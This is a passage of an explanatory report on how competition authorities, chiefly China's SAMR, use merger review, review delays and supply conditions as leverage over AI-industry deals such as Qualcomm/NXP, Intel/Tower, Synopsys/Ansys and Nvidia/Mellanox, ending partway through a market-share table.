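# Merger review as a geopolitical lever over the AI industry

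## How merger review works and where national interest enters it

In merger review, a competition authority examines a merger and can clear it, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. The review is meant to prevent mergers that would give companies the power to raise prices or shut out competitors. Most large economies review big deals between companies that sell there, wherever the companies are based. Two American firms that want to merge may therefore need approval from Brussels and Beijing as well as Washington.

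That overlap gives governments leverage over foreign industries. In 2020, for example, the American chip designer Nvidia could complete its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, only after promising China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) that it would keep supplying Chinese customers. SAMR is China's competition authority and took over merger review from the Ministry of Commerce in 2018. Decisions by SAMR and its American, European and British counterparts affect which acquisitions can go ahead among companies that build advanced AI and their suppliers.

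### From signing to closing

Suppose two American companies sign a merger agreement. One designs chips, and the other makes chip-design software. Neither owns a factory in China, but both sell there. Their lawyers first add up last year's sales in each country and compare the totals with each authority's filing threshold, the sales or deal size above which companies must notify the authority before closing.

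According to lawyers at King & Wood in Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), companies must file in China if at least two of them each sold more than 800 million yuan (about $112 million) there and their combined sales passed either 12 billion yuan worldwide or 4 billion yuan in China. The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) sets its main threshold at €5 billion of combined worldwide sales, with at least two companies each selling more than €250 million in the Union. American law starts from the size of the deal, which must be at least $133.9 million in 2026 under the *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*, issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger review with the Department of Justice. In some cases authorities can also review a deal below the threshold.

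The United States exempts some deals between foreign companies from merger filing. Under a regulation that the website CustomsMobile reproduces, a foreign company buying another's assets abroad need not file if their combined American sales and their combined American assets are both below a set figure ($294.5 million in 2026), unless the deal is very large. In a passage that the law firm SRZ quotes, the FTC justified a similar exemption on grounds of comity, the courtesy that states show to one another's legal systems. China has no equivalent exemption. According to the King & Wood lawyers, companies that meet the sales thresholds must file in China even if the deal has nothing to do with the Chinese market.

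The National People's Congress' *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) bars companies from closing a notifiable deal until they have filed it (Article 26) and SAMR has either decided or run out of time (Articles 30 and 31). European and American law contain similar bans. In Britain, companies need not file, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open a review itself and order the two businesses to stay separate in the meantime.

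SAMR has 30 days for an initial review, which is enough for most deals. It can then take another 90 days, plus up to 60 more if the companies agree, if their documents need checking or if circumstances have changed materially, for a total of 180 days. If SAMR misses a deadline, the companies may close the deal. The whole process can take longer than 180 days because the review period starts only when SAMR accepts the filing as complete, and no law limits how long that takes. The King & Wood lawyers say it usually takes one to two months. Bai and Man (2025), in *Merger Control in China*, write that it can take several months, partly because of the regulator's own priorities. Article 32 also lets SAMR suspend the legal deadline, or "stop the clock", when the companies fail to supply documents, when a new fact needs verifying, or when the companies ask for a pause while SAMR assesses conditions.

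The European Commission, which reviews the largest deals for the whole Union, follows the same two steps. The first lasts 25 working days, and the second adds 90 if the Commission has serious doubts. Extensions can bring the second step to 125 working days. The Commission can pause its deadline too, but only where one of the companies is responsible for the missing information. In the United States, the first waiting period is usually 30 days. According to the FTC, the agency can then issue a "second request", a large demand for documents and data, and another 30 days begin once both companies have substantially complied.

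A review that runs its course ends in unconditional clearance, clearance with conditions, or prohibition. Unconditional clearance is the normal outcome, and SAMR gave it to 687 of the 706 filings it dealt with in 2025. Conditions are binding promises by the companies to sell a business or to behave in a certain way, for instance by continuing to supply customers on fair terms. In China, promises about behaviour usually bind the companies for five to ten years. SAMR has also required buyers to run the acquired business as an independent company for some years, a condition that is rare elsewhere. SAMR formally cannot impose conditions the companies refuse, but it has the stronger bargaining position because it can prohibit the deal if they offer nothing it finds adequate.

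The systems differ most in how they prohibit mergers. SAMR and the Commission can prohibit a merger by their own decision, which the companies can then challenge in court. An American agency has to persuade a judge to stop the deal, and without a court order the companies can close when the waiting period ends, so the agency has less leverage in a contested case. In China, the King & Wood lawyers know of no successful appeal against a SAMR merger decision, and the first company to take its own case to court, the drug maker Tobishi, lost in March 2025.

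### Why foreign companies comply

Merger regulators claim authority over foreign companies that sell in their markets. Article 2 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China's domestic market. The European regulation likewise covers companies with substantial operations in the Union, wherever they are based.

If companies close a merger without permission, SAMR can order them to undo it. It can also fine them up to 10% of the previous year's turnover if the deal may harm competition, or up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if it does not. In extremely serious cases, it can multiply the fine by two to five. The European ceiling is also 10% of turnover. The American penalty was $53,088 a day in early 2026, according to the law firm Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*.

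The fines SAMR has imposed are far below those ceilings. In the six failure-to-notify decisions it published between the start of 2025 and mid-May 2026, they ranged from 800,000 to 2 million yuan, which would not deter a large chip company. Access to the Chinese market is probably the stronger reason to comply. SAMR cannot seize an office in California, but it can act against a company's Chinese subsidiaries and contracts, and the company will need Chinese regulators' cooperation again. A firm that earns a good part of its revenue in China would usually lose more by giving up that market than by giving up the merger. Companies have sometimes considered closing the deal everywhere except in China, but the King & Wood lawyers warn that this would usually need discussion with the authorities too.

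### What the authorities worry about

The AI industry is unusually exposed to this kind of review because it depends on a chain of specialised companies that sell across borders. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, sell chip-design software. Nvidia and a few competitors design the chips that train and run AI models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean firms make much of the fast memory used with them. Networking equipment connects thousands of chips into one system. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run many of the data centres, where frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, buy computing power. Google does several of these things. At some stages only two or three companies can do the work, so a merger there affects every company further down the chain.

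The simplest worry is that when two of the few makers of a product merge, customers have one fewer alternative, and the merged company can raise prices or put less effort into improving the product. The remaining firms may also find it easier to coordinate with one another. Authorities gauge the risk with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A market of four companies with equal shares scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of them merge, the score rises by 1,250 to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. Under its guidelines, SAMR presumes that a merger is harmful if it raises the score by more than 200 to a level above 1,800, and the companies must then rebut that presumption.

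The merger imagined above raises a different concern because the two companies are not rivals, and one sells software that the other uses. Other chip designers need the software too. The merged company could help its own chips by refusing to sell them the software, charging them more, or giving them new versions late. Lawyers call this foreclosure. To judge whether it is likely, an authority asks whether the merged company would be able to do it and whether the profit from extra chip sales would make up for the loss of software customers. The authority may also worry that the software business would tell the chip business what it knows about its customers' unreleased designs.

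A third case is a merger between makers of products that customers use together, such as chips and networking equipment. The merged firm can sell them only as a bundle, or make its chips work badly with other firms' equipment. In its December 2025 guidelines on these mergers and on mergers between suppliers and customers, SAMR generally presumes no harm below a 25% market share and harm above 50%.

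Foreclosure matters most to this report because the usual remedy is a promise by the merged company to keep supplying its customers. A government that wants secure access to foreign technology would ask for the same promise.

### Where the law leaves room for national interest

All four jurisdictions start from competition. They differ in what else may count, and in who decides.

Chinese law leaves the most room for national interest. Article 33 of the Anti-Monopoly Law requires SAMR to consider market shares, barriers to entry, technological progress, consumers and the merger's effect on "the development of the national economy". Under SAMR's more detailed rules, this last factor includes the development of the industries concerned, which plausibly covers harm to a Chinese industry that the government is trying to build. Article 34 also lets SAMR allow a harmful merger if the companies prove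 that it is in the public interest. SAMR can consult the regulators in charge of an industry about a deal, and Article 4 places all anti-monopoly work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

Under Article 34, SAMR may prohibit a merger only if it harms or may harm competition, and under Article 35 the purpose of conditions is to reduce that harm. On a strict reading, SAMR may weigh a merger's effect on the national economy but may not prohibit the merger or impose conditions for that reason alone. SAMR probably does not follow this strict reading in practice. The King & Wood lawyers, who represent companies before SAMR, write that reviews "can also extend to non-competition factors such as national security, industrial policy". They cite the merger of Korean Air and Asiana Airlines, in which SAMR imposed a condition about data protection.

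The American test is much narrower. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, printed in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". It contains no national-interest factor, so an agency that sued over trade policy alone would have no case under it. But the section does not control whether an agency sues. An agency can drop an investigation or settle, so a government that wants a merger to go through for strategic reasons can let it proceed without any judge having to accept those reasons.

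The European Commission must prohibit a merger that would "significantly impede effective competition". It may consider technical and economic progress, but only if consumers benefit and competition does not suffer, which leaves little room for building national champions. National interest enters through the member states. Under Article 21(4), a member state may take its own measures to protect public security, media plurality or the soundness of banks and insurers, but must first ask the Commission to recognise any other interest. A government can use this exception to obstruct a deal that the Commission has cleared, but not to rescue one that it has prohibited.

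The regulation also reflects an early concern that other countries might use merger review strategically. Under Article 24, member states report the difficulties their companies face with mergers in countries outside the Union. If a country treats European companies worse than the Union treats that country's companies, the Commission can seek a mandate to negotiate.

In Britain, the CMA decides ordinary cases on whether a merger substantially lessens competition. But under the Enterprise Act 2002, a minister can issue a public-interest intervention notice on specified grounds and then take the final decision. The minister accepts the CMA's findings on competition but weighs them against other interests. The grounds include media plurality and the stability of the financial system, which the government added in 2008 so that Lloyds TSB could buy the failing bank HBOS. National security was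 also a ground until the National Security and Investment Act 2021 moved it into a separate system. The British route is narrower and more transparent than the Chinese one, because the minister has to name the interest at stake.

### Investment security review and export controls

Merger review is easy to confuse with two other instruments that governments use on the same companies.

| | What sets it off | Official ground | Who decides in the United States | Who decides in China |
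|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | A merger of companies with enough local business, whatever their nationality | Harm to competition | FTC or Department of Justice, with the courts | SAMR |
| Investment security review | A foreign investor buying into a domestic business | National security | CFIUS, a committee of government departments | An office in the planning agency, the NDRC |
| Export controls | The sale of specified technology abroad | National security and foreign policy | Mainly the Department of Commerce | Mainly the Ministry of Commerce |

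A single deal can face both merger review and security review. Article 38 of the Anti-Monopoly Law provides for a security review on top of merger review when a foreign investor takes over a Chinese business and national security is at stake. The two reviews differ in their grounds, officials and cases. The NDRC's office, not SAMR, blocked Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus in April 2026. Export controls apply even without a merger. American limits on selling advanced chips and chip-design software to China can conflict with a company's promise to SAMR to keep supplying Chinese customers.

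Merger review became a strategic tool largely because it covers deals that investment security review does not. Investment security review protects domestic businesses from foreign buyers, so it generally does not apply when two foreign companies merge abroad, even if Chinese factories depend on both. *China's Anti-Monopoly Merger Control and National Security* (Jin and Li, 2023) argues that merger review became China's "sole line of defence" for secure supplies in such deals, and gives the example of the merger of Glencore and Xstrata, two Swiss-based mining companies. The paper attributes this role to the law's reach abroad, its flexible assessment and its conditions tailored to each deal, and to the Ministry of Commerce's control of both merger review and foreign investment. SAMR took over merger review in 2018, but the other three factors remain.

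Jin and Li think the practice undermines the law's proper aims of protecting competition and efficiency, and would prefer a security review that applies to companies of any nationality. They also do not regard China as unique. In their view, before the European Union had a common system for screening foreign investment, it arguably used merger review to check on Chinese state ownership, by treating Chinese state-owned companies as parts of a single economic entity.

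### What counts as strategic use

A merger decision, delay or condition is a strategic use of merger review if it serves trade, security or industrial aims and competition analysis alone does not explain it. The second requirement is needed because a decision that helps domestic industry may still be sound competition policy. The customers a merger would harm are often domestic companies.

This makes motive hard to prove. In 2025, SAMR cleared the merger of the grain traders Bunge and Viterra on condition that they keep supplying soybeans, barley and rapeseed to China on fair terms. The two companies competed for Chinese buyers, so the condition may have been meant to protect competition. But SAMR measured their strength in the market for imported crops, excluding those grown in China, and the law firm JunHe, in the same Chambers guide, sees concern for food security in both the analysis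 and the condition. Both explanations fit the outcome, and SAMR would not need to hide a concern for food security, because Article 33 makes the national economy a lawful factor.

The American chip company Qualcomm's failed attempt to buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, is harder still to interpret. The long Chinese review coincided with the US-China trade war, which suggests retaliation. Yet according to the King & Wood lawyers, Chinese companies consistently complained that Qualcomm would extend its patent licensing into mobile payments and self-driving cars, and that the remedies it had offered in Europe would not protect them. Officials may have acted on both motives, perhaps without separating them.

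The public record is least complete for the reviews in which pressure is easiest to apply. SAMR must announce prohibitions and conditions, but it has no duty to explain a review that drags on until the companies abandon the deal. Published decisions can also be incomplete. When SAMR cleared Keysight's purchase of Spirent, a competing maker of network-testing equipment, in 2025, it kept one of the conditions secret. Companies that expect to need SAMR's approval again have little reason to complain in public.

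The remaining evidence is indirect. Analysts can compare SAMR's handling of a deal with how other authorities handled it, check whether its timing follows events in trade policy, and ask whether a condition goes further than the harm requires. Each of these tests can mislead. For example, Chinese customers may depend on a supplier more heavily than European ones do, in which case an authority concerned only with competition would impose a stricter condition in China.

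## Delay: how an unfinished review puts pressure on companies and governments

A competition authority can stop a merger without prohibiting it by leaving the review unfinished until the outside date, the date in the merger contract after which either company may withdraw. According to the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, a pharmaceutical deal that SAMR blocked in July 2025 was only the fourth merger China had formally prohibited since its Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008. Qualcomm's planned purchase of NXP and Intel's planned purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chip manufacturer, are not among the four, but both deals collapsed while the companies waited for Chinese approval.

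For a government, delay has some advantages over prohibition. Liu and Li (2025) explain in *Merger Control 2025* that Article 65 of the law lets companies ask SAMR to reconsider a decision before they take it to court. Until SAMR makes a decision, companies have nothing to appeal. The government can also deny that it means any harm, and it can still approve the deal if relations with the other country improve.

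### How a review outlasts its deadline

A Chinese merger review has three phases, of 30, 90 and 60 days, and should end within 180 days of SAMR accepting the filing. In practice, it can last much longer.

Before 2022, reviews that went past day 180 usually did so because the companies withdrew their filing shortly before the deadline and submitted it again, which reset the count to zero. Refiling was formally voluntary, but companies that refused would have forced the authority to decide at once on a case it considered unresolved, and they risked a prohibition.

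The 2022 amendment to the law allowed SAMR to stop the review clock, so it no longer needs companies to withdraw their filings. Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus* describes a 17-month pause in the review of the merger between the Japanese air cargo carriers ANA and Nippon Cargo, and a pause of more than 11 months for the grain traders Bunge and Viterra. SAMR restarted the clock on the grain merger on 6 June 2025 and cleared the deal on 12 June, so it had presumably done nearly all its work during the pause.

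A long pause in a merger review is weak evidence that the delay is strategic. ANA and Nippon Cargo would together carry 40–45% of air cargo between China and Japan, around three times the share of their largest competitor, which would worry any competition authority. Slaughter and May's *Lower Bar for Merger Scrutiny* (2023) reports that SAMR also paused its review of a takeover within the Chinese pharmaceutical industry. Most reviews finish well before the deadline. In the first half of 2024, SAMR took an average of 18 days to review simple cases, according to Fangda Partners.

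### What a company will give up to end the wait

A simple model shows how much a buyer will concede. Let S be its gain from the deal, F the fee it owes the other company if it abandons the deal, and L its loss from closing without Chinese approval, including fines and lost business in China. SAMR offers clearance on a condition that would cost the buyer C. The buyer can then:

- accept the condition, and gain S − C
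- abandon the deal, and lose F
- close without approval, and gain S − L

The buyer is better off accepting a condition than abandoning the deal if the condition's cost, C, is less than S + F. Accepting is also better than closing without approval if C is less than L. The buyer therefore accepts any condition that costs less than both S + F and L.

Suppose that S is $3 billion, F is $0.5 billion and L is $2 billion. Compared with unconditional clearance, the buyer would be $3.5 billion worse off if it abandoned the deal and $2 billion worse off if it defied SAMR, so it will concede up to $2 billion. The table varies these numbers, which are all invented for illustration.

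| Case (billions of dollars) | S | F | L | S + F | Most the buyer concedes | If SAMR asks for more, the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | closes without approval |
| After a long wait | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | abandons the deal |
| Larger business in China | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | abandons the deal |
| Almost no business in China | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.1 | closes without approval |

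Delay makes a deal worth less to the companies involved. The buyer may be paying interest on money it borrowed for the deal, while engineers leave and customers hold back orders. For example, Synopsys borrowed $10 billion by issuing notes in March 2025 to buy Ansys, according to Synopsys' *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator. It could not close the deal until July.

In the table, a wait that cuts S from 3 to 1 also cuts the largest concession from 2 to 1.5. If S fell below −0.5, the buyer would abandon the deal even if SAMR cleared it unconditionally. So an authority that waits too long has less to gain. Early in a review, however, the prospect of delay helps the authority. Even a buyer that was sure of unconditional clearance after the wait would end up with 1 instead of 3, so it would accept a condition costing up to 2 in order to close now. An authority that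 wants a concession should therefore settle while the deal is still valuable, while one that wants the deal to fail can wait for the outside date.

The fee makes the buyer more willing to concede whenever S + F is the smaller number. As the outside date approaches, the other company may prefer collecting the fee to completing a deal it no longer finds attractive.

China's leverage over foreign companies depends on L. If a buyer had no customers, staff or suppliers in China, L would be near zero and the buyer could ignore SAMR. L is hard to estimate for a real company. SAMR's fines for closing without approval have been small, and it published the first one under the amended law only in the second quarter of 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *Antitrust in China and Across the Region* (2024). At the other extreme, Takshashila Institution's *China Doubles Down on Weaponising Antitrust Regulations*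 warns of a complete ban on operating in China. A ban would presumably need a legal basis outside the Anti-Monopoly Law, but officials could do a company a lot of damage without banning it.

The model leaves out the merger contract, which usually makes regulatory approval a condition of closing, so the buyer may not be free to close without it. The model also depends on the authority wanting something the buyer can give. If Beijing wants Washington to lift an export control, the buyer can only lobby its own government, which must then decide whether it values the policy more than the merger.

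### Qualcomm and NXP

In October 2016, Qualcomm agreed to buy NXP, which makes chips for cars and connected devices, for $44 billion. By January 2018 it had eight of the nine approvals it needed and was missing only China's, as Semiconductor Today (2018) reported. The FTC had cleared the deal without a second request, and the European Commission had cleared it with conditions.

In April 2018, Qualcomm announced that it and NXP had withdrawn and refiled their Chinese merger application at the request of the Ministry of Commerce, which was about to hand merger review over to SAMR. The companies moved the deadline for completing the deal from 25 April to 25 July, and Qualcomm promised to pay NXP the termination fee the next morning if any approval was still missing. Qualcomm had also refiled in the United States because merger clearance there lapses after a year.

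Relations between the US and Chinese governments were getting worse. The US Commerce Department had banned shipments to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and NXP (2018) reported that the ban had hurt its own sales. According to the law firm McDermott's *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP*, public reports suggested Qualcomm was close to satisfying the Chinese officials. Then, in early July, the Trump administration threatened large new tariffs, and the review appeared to run into difficulties.

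The outside date passed without a decision. Qualcomm ended the deal and paid NXP $2 billion, about 4.5% of the purchase price. On 27 July, SAMR said Qualcomm's proposed remedies had not yet met its competition concerns and that it regretted the companies' decision to abandon the deal. Chinese regulators denied any connection with the trade war.

In December 2018, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in their countries' trade war. The White House then announced that Xi was "open to approving the previously unapproved Qualcomm-NXP deal" if the companies presented it again. Qualcomm replied that the deadline had expired and that it considered the matter closed (Meyer, 2018, *U.S. and China Talk Up Qualcomm-NXP Merger. There's Just One Problem*).

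The White House statement is the best evidence of strategic use in this case. If it is accurate, China's president treated a competition decision as something he could offer in trade talks, four months after SAMR had cited unresolved competition concerns. But it is one government's account of a private conversation, and an offer made in December does not prove why SAMR did not approve the deal in July. The competition concerns were also real. The European Commission had demanded conditions too, and Chinese companies had complained about Qualcomm's patent licensing. The handover from the ministry to SAMR may also have delayed the review. McDermott's lawyers thought the deal a good candidate for retaliation partly because it raised legitimate competition issues. That seems right, because a government that wants to hide its motive would choose such a case.

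Qualcomm's decision also gives a rough lower limit for L. Qualcomm paid $2 billion and gave up the deal. If the contract allowed it to close without approval, it must have expected defying SAMR to cost more than $2 billion plus whatever NXP was still worth to it. That is plausible, since the same announcement listed preliminary agreements worth $2 billion with four Chinese phone makers, Lenovo, OPPO, Vivo and Xiaomi.

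### Intel and Tower

Intel agreed to buy Tower for $5.4 billion in February 2022, to expand its business of making chips for other companies. American and European authorities cleared the deal, according to ITPro's *Intel faces $353 million in fees as Tower Semiconductor merger called off*. Intel had planned to close by the first quarter of 2023 and later extended the deadline. Its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, travelled to China in July 2023 to ask for approval, but China had not given it by the final deadline of 15 August. The companies ended the deal the next day, and Intel paid Tower $353 million, about 6.5% of the price.

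The Associated Press's *Intel is backing off a $5.4 billion deal* (2023) links the deal's failure to the dispute between the United States and China over chips. The United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips, and in July 2023 China restricted exports of two metals used in computer chips. According to the article, SAMR appeared to have "dragged its feet" on mergers involving American companies.

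The companies were more guarded, and neither named China in its statement. Intel said the deal ended because it could not obtain the required approvals in time. In *Tower Announces Termination of Intel Acquisition Agreement* (2023), Tower Semiconductor said it had received "no indications" about a required approval. Because SAMR never issued a decision, outsiders cannot compare its concerns with those of the American and European authorities, and the argument that the delay was strategic rests almost entirely on timing. Tower's wording, if taken literally, also suggests that the companies had little to bargain over, because they did not know what conditions SAMR wanted.

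Companies can prepare for this kind of delay in the merger contract. After the NXP deal failed, McDermott's lawyers advised clients to set a flexible outside date, agree on a reasonable fee in case SAMR did not act, and expect conditions specific to China. Synopsys and Ansys signed their contract five months after Intel gave up on Tower. Ansys (2024) disclosed that the outside date could be extended to as late as January 2026, two years after signing, and that Synopsys would owe $1.5 billion if the deal failed for certain regulatory reasons.

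### Synopsys and Ansys

Synopsys announced its $35 billion purchase of Ansys, which makes simulation software that chip designers use to test their designs, in January 2024. Synopsys, Cadence and the German company Siemens together hold more than 70% of the Chinese market for chip-design software, according to a Xinhua report cited in Wang's *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs*.

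The Synopsys/Ansys deal fell below China's filing threshold, but SAMR called it in on 14 May 2024. According to O'Melveny's *China's SAMR Tests Its 'Call In' Power in Synopsys/Ansys* (2024), Chinese customers had reportedly told SAMR that spring they feared the merged company would bundle its products or make them work badly with other software, and had also raised the effect of American export controls on their supply. The companies filed on 10 July 2024.

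Other authorities wanted the companies to sell two businesses whose products overlapped. On 5 March 2025, the CMA accepted binding promises from the companies instead of opening a longer investigation. The European Commission cleared the deal on similar terms, and on 28 May the FTC announced an order requiring the sales.

One day later, Synopsys received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting its sales to China. Reuters reported that the Trump administration imposed the new controls, which covered chip-design software, jet engines and other goods, after an earlier trade agreement faltered over China's curbs on mineral exports. Synopsys stopped all sales in China and cut Chinese users off from its support website. By 12 June it had resumed some sales, but not of its core design software.

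On 13 June, the *Financial Times* reported that SAMR had postponed its approval, which people close to the deal had expected by the end of the month. According to Design & Reuse's summary of the article, *Chinese regulator holds off on clearing $35B Synopsys-Ansys merger* (2025), one source said the American software ban had complicated the approval, while another attributed the delay to the deal's complexity and saw no direct link to the trade war.

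American and Chinese negotiators had just reached a tentative truce in London when Synopsys announced on 30 June that it had clearance everywhere except China, where the review was "at an advanced stage". On 2 July, the Commerce Department withdrew its restrictions on Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) describes this as part of a deal to ease restrictions on both sides. SAMR approved the merger on 14 July, and the companies closed it on 17 July.

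The approval came one day before the outside date, then 15 July. The timing was less tight than it looks, because the contract already allowed for an extension, and on 15 July the companies agreed on a new date anyway.

SAMR imposed eight conditions, and those on the companies' behaviour last for ten years. The companies had to:

- sell Synopsys' optical and photonic simulation business
- sell Ansys' software for analysing the power consumption of chips
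- honour existing contracts and supply design software to Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms
- refrain from bundling their products
- keep supporting the industry-standard file formats that their design software already supported
- maintain agreements that let their products work with other companies' software, and renew them on request
- make new agreements of this kind with other design-software companies
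- meet one further condition that SAMR kept secret

The two sales matched what the European and British authorities had required. According to Fangda Partners, no other authority imposed the promises about supply and compatibility. The firm's lawyers think these promises are meant to secure China's supply and leave room for early-stage Chinese design-software companies. A competition authority could also defend them on ordinary competition grounds. The companies' combined share reached 70–75% in some of the markets SAMR examined, and customers with few alternatives are exposed to bundling and poor compatibility.

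The companies seem to have given up little to meet the conditions. Schnitger Corporation's *China finally grants approval for Synopsys+Ansys* (2025), by an analyst of engineering software, notes that the companies had already arranged to sell both businesses to Keysight, and calls the other promises mostly good business practice. The analyst also doubts that SAMR could do much if the companies broke a promise several years later. In the bargaining model, a buyer facing a $1.5 billion fee and the loss of a $35 billion purchase would have conceded much more, unless it thought it could withstand the consequences of defying SAMR. Either SAMR wanted only what it asked for, or the Chinese government got something else from Washington.

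### Did Beijing trade the approval for an end to the curbs?

Many observers connected the approval with the trade talks. *China approves Synopsys-Ansys deal, signaling easing of US-China tensions* (2025), from the research firm Trivium China, interpreted it as a sign of improving relations. The timing is consistent with an exchange, since SAMR cleared the deal 12 days after Washington lifted the curbs. Xi's reported offer to approve the NXP deal also makes an exchange more plausible.

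The curbs may instead have changed what SAMR had to assess. SAMR wanted a promise that the merged company would keep supplying Chinese customers. Between 29 May and 2 July, Synopsys could not have kept that promise for its core software without an American licence. To clear the deal in June, SAMR would have had to accept a promise the company could not keep or drop the condition. Once Washington lifted the curbs, the company could keep the promise again. Approval soon after 2 July would be expected under either explanation, so the timing does not show which is right.

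SAMR did not stop the review clock in response to the software curbs, because the pause began before Synopsys received the American letter. On 30 May, MLex's *Synopsys, Ansys deal review clock suspended in China* (2025) reported that SAMR had stopped the clock at least a week earlier. The pause had therefore begun by 23 May, at least six days before the letter arrived. This is consistent with Fangda Partners' figures of 369 days for the whole review, including 57 with the clock stopped. If those 57 days were a single pause that lasted until the approval, it began on 18 May. If SAMR restarted the clock before approving the deal, the pause began even earlier.

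SAMR may simply have been running out of time. The law allows at most 180 days for a review, and the 57-day pause brings the total to 237. At least 132 of the 369 days therefore didn't count toward the legal time limit, most likely because SAMR had not yet accepted the filing as complete. By late May the review was in its third and last phase. If the companies and SAMR were still negotiating conditions, SAMR would have needed a pause at about that point even in a year with little trade conflict.

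None of this rules out a political motive. SAMR could have stopped the clock for ordinary reasons in May and kept it stopped for political ones in June. Synopsys' statement that the review was at an advanced stage could describe a negotiation that was nearly over or a finished approval that officials were holding back. Relations were already bad before 29 May, so the pause could also have been a response to an earlier American measure.

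The conditions somewhat support the supply explanation. They closely match what Chinese customers, already worried about export controls, had reportedly asked for in spring 2024, a year before the curbs. Still, SAMR could have settled the conditions by June and then waited for Washington to act.

The curbs most likely lengthened a pause that had already begun, at least partly by making the supply condition unworkable. Officials may also have linked the merger to the curbs in their talks, but the public evidence does not show that they did.

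The case also shows that bad relations do not by themselves block American deals. Slaughter and May's lawyers point out that SAMR cleared this one even though it had almost every risk factor, with two American companies in a sensitive industry at a tense moment. *China Is Clearing More Global Deals* (Foster and Zhu, 2025) likewise argues that China has kept approving large foreign mergers despite the political uncertainty.

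Washington faced much the same practical problem under either explanation. By restricting software exports, it had put a leading US technology company's $35 billion purchase at risk. The review was still open, so Beijing did not have to threaten anything.

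## Conditions: Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox and China's supply requirements

A pending merger review puts pressure on a company only until the deal closes, but the conditions of approval can bind the company for years. Nvidia completed its purchase of Mellanox in April 2020. In December 2026, it was still subject to SAMR's conditions, and SAMR was still investigating it for breaking them. Members of the US Congress were also asking about a promise to SAMR that neither Nvidia nor SAMR had published.

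### The usual conditions

In technology deals, SAMR relies heavily on promises about behaviour. These have to be monitored, unlike a condition to sell a business, which ends with the sale. They also give the authority something to enforce later, perhaps when relations between the two governments have changed.

The most important condition is a promise to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The phrase comes from patent licensing, where companies have argued for decades over its meaning. No formula gives the fair price of a chip, so SAMR has a lot of discretion to decide whether a company has kept the promise.

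SAMR often bans bundling as well, so that customers can buy one of the merged company's products without the other. It may also require interoperability, meaning the products must keep working with competitors' products. Otherwise, the company could shut out a rival while still selling to everyone, for instance by changing a software interface or sharing technical details late.

Some buyers must also run the acquired business separately. In 2012, the Ministry of Commerce let the American disk-drive maker Western Digital buy Hitachi's disk-drive business only if it kept the business as an independent competitor. The ministry relaxed that condition in 2015.

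SAMR adapts these conditions to each deal. In December 2021, it allowed the South Korean company SK hynix to buy Intel's flash-memory business, including a factory in Dalian, China, for $9 billion. Both companies made solid-state drives for data centres. SK hynix promised to charge Chinese customers no more for these drives than the average price over the previous 24 months, to expand its output for five years, and to help another company enter the market.

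A competition authority could defend the last promise because a new competitor would replace the one the merger removed. But the promise would also suit a government trying to build up its own memory industry.

A month later, SAMR cleared the purchase of Xilinx by AMD, an American competitor of Nvidia and Intel. Xilinx made chips that customers can reprogram after manufacture. AMD agreed to supply China on fair terms, not to bundle its products, and to keep them interoperable with other companies' chips. It also had to keep Xilinx's chips compatible with processors based on designs from the British company Arm, which several Chinese chip designers use.

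The European Commission had cleared both deals without conditions. That is some evidence that SAMR wanted more than it needed to protect competition, although the deals may also have posed a greater risk to Chinese customers.

### Why AI clusters need Mellanox's products

Mellanox made adapters and switches that connect servers in a data centre. It was the leading supplier of InfiniBand, a fast networking standard that supercomputers use, and it also sold equipment for Ethernet, the more common standard.

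Developers train a large AI model by splitting the work among thousands of chips. After each step, the chips exchange results before they continue. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds of computing. If the exchange takes 1 second, the chips compute for about 91% of the time. If it takes 10 seconds, they compute for only half the time, and the developer needs almost twice as many chips to finish on the same date. In practice, engineers overlap some of the exchange with the computing, which reduces the idle time but does not eliminate it.

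Networking matters even more to a developer that cannot buy the best chips, because using more chips to make up for weaker ones means more connections between them. According to CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in a technical report that it had trained a model on lower-grade Nvidia chips connected with Mellanox technology.

Mellanox's Chinese customers included the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Tencent. According to CBS News, the company earned $372 million of its $1.3 billion revenue in China in 2019, or about 28%.

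### The decision of 2020

Nvidia announced its $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox in March 2019. *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), by the American law firm Akin Gump, gives the most detailed account of the Chinese review. The companies filed in April, but SAMR took almost four months to accept the filing as complete. They withdrew it on 9 February 2020, about two days before the 180-day limit, and refiled. SAMR approved the deal on 16 April, 362 days after the first filing.

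China approved the deal faster than some experts had expected. Akin Gump's lawyers suggest that Nvidia offered strong remedies early to avoid long negotiations during the pandemic, but they think a more important reason was China's wish to look like a responsible country that welcomed global business.

Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete with each other, so SAMR's concern was that customers use their products together. It found that both companies had very large market shares:

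| Product | Company | Share worldwide | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models) | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
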